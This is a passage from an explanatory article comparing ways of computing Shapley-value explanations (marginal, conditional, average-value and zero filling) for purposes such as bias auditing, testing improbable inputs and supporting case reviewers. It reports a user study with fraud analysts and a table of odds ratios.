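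The first purpose includes looking for indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional filling still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features the model uses. An auditor could detect a link to a sensitive feature in the same way, though checking the correlations would also work. But a conditional value can't show that a feature causes the outcome.

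For the second purpose, a strange prediction for a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg hardly matters if the hospital never sees such patients. Similarly, the Shapley value of 448 for one house's tax rate in the Boston housing regression doesn't help anyone understand that house's predicted price.

For the third purpose, the same number is a useful warning of how badly the regression could fail if tax rates stopped following their usual pattern. Models in use do receive improbable inputs. A clerk may type 70 instead of 9, or a new drug may lower blood pressure in older patients, as in Zhu and Apley's example. The density limit in Automated Dependence Plots keeps the search out of improbable regions, but a hospital worried about typing errors might want to search them.

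Even then, marginal filling is a crude test, because it mixes values from different records at random, regardless of which unusual combinations are likely to occur. The hospital could instead take its older patients' records, lower the blood pressure values by the drug's expected effect, and run the model on the edited records. It would still need outcomes or medical judgment to tell whether the predictions were right.

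### A trial with fraud analysts

People who review individual cases have yet another purpose, to make the right decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether the choice of Shapley value affects these reviewers. The study recorded 3,735 reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. Each participant saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, then decided whether the case was risky. The researchers used eight versions of the Shapley value and sometimes showed no explanation.

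The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions, with standard errors in parentheses. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How hidden features were filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.14) | 1.11 (0.14) | 1.18 (0.14) |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.23) | 1.20 (0.16) | 1.52 (0.19) |
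| Conditional | 0.99 (0.19) | 1.58 (0.20) | 1.23 (0.14) |
| Average value | 1.05 (0.21) | 1.49 (0.19) | 1.17 (0.14) |
| Zero | 1.04 (0.20) | 1.20 (0.15) | 0.57 (0.06) |

No version reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, but conditional filling raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 percent. The researchers see this as a risk of overreliance on the model. Participants found the explanations clearest when each hidden feature's value came from a different record. That version breaks every link between the hidden features, so it should produce the most unrealistic combinations of the three versions that draw on the data.

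These results don't settle which values are correct. Given the standard errors, conditional filling could have lowered the odds of a correct decision by about 30 percent or raised them by about 40 percent. To save time, the researchers also used neural networks to approximate the Shapley values. The networks picked the right top feature in 80 percent of cases for marginal filling but only 63 percent for conditional filling, so participants often saw inaccurate conditional values. The study left out region-restricted values as too demanding for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

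The study also didn't ask participants to predict the model's output for a changed record. Marginal values would probably be more helpful for that task if one field changed and the rest stayed the same. Conditional values should be more useful for guessing the model's prediction from only some of a person's features.
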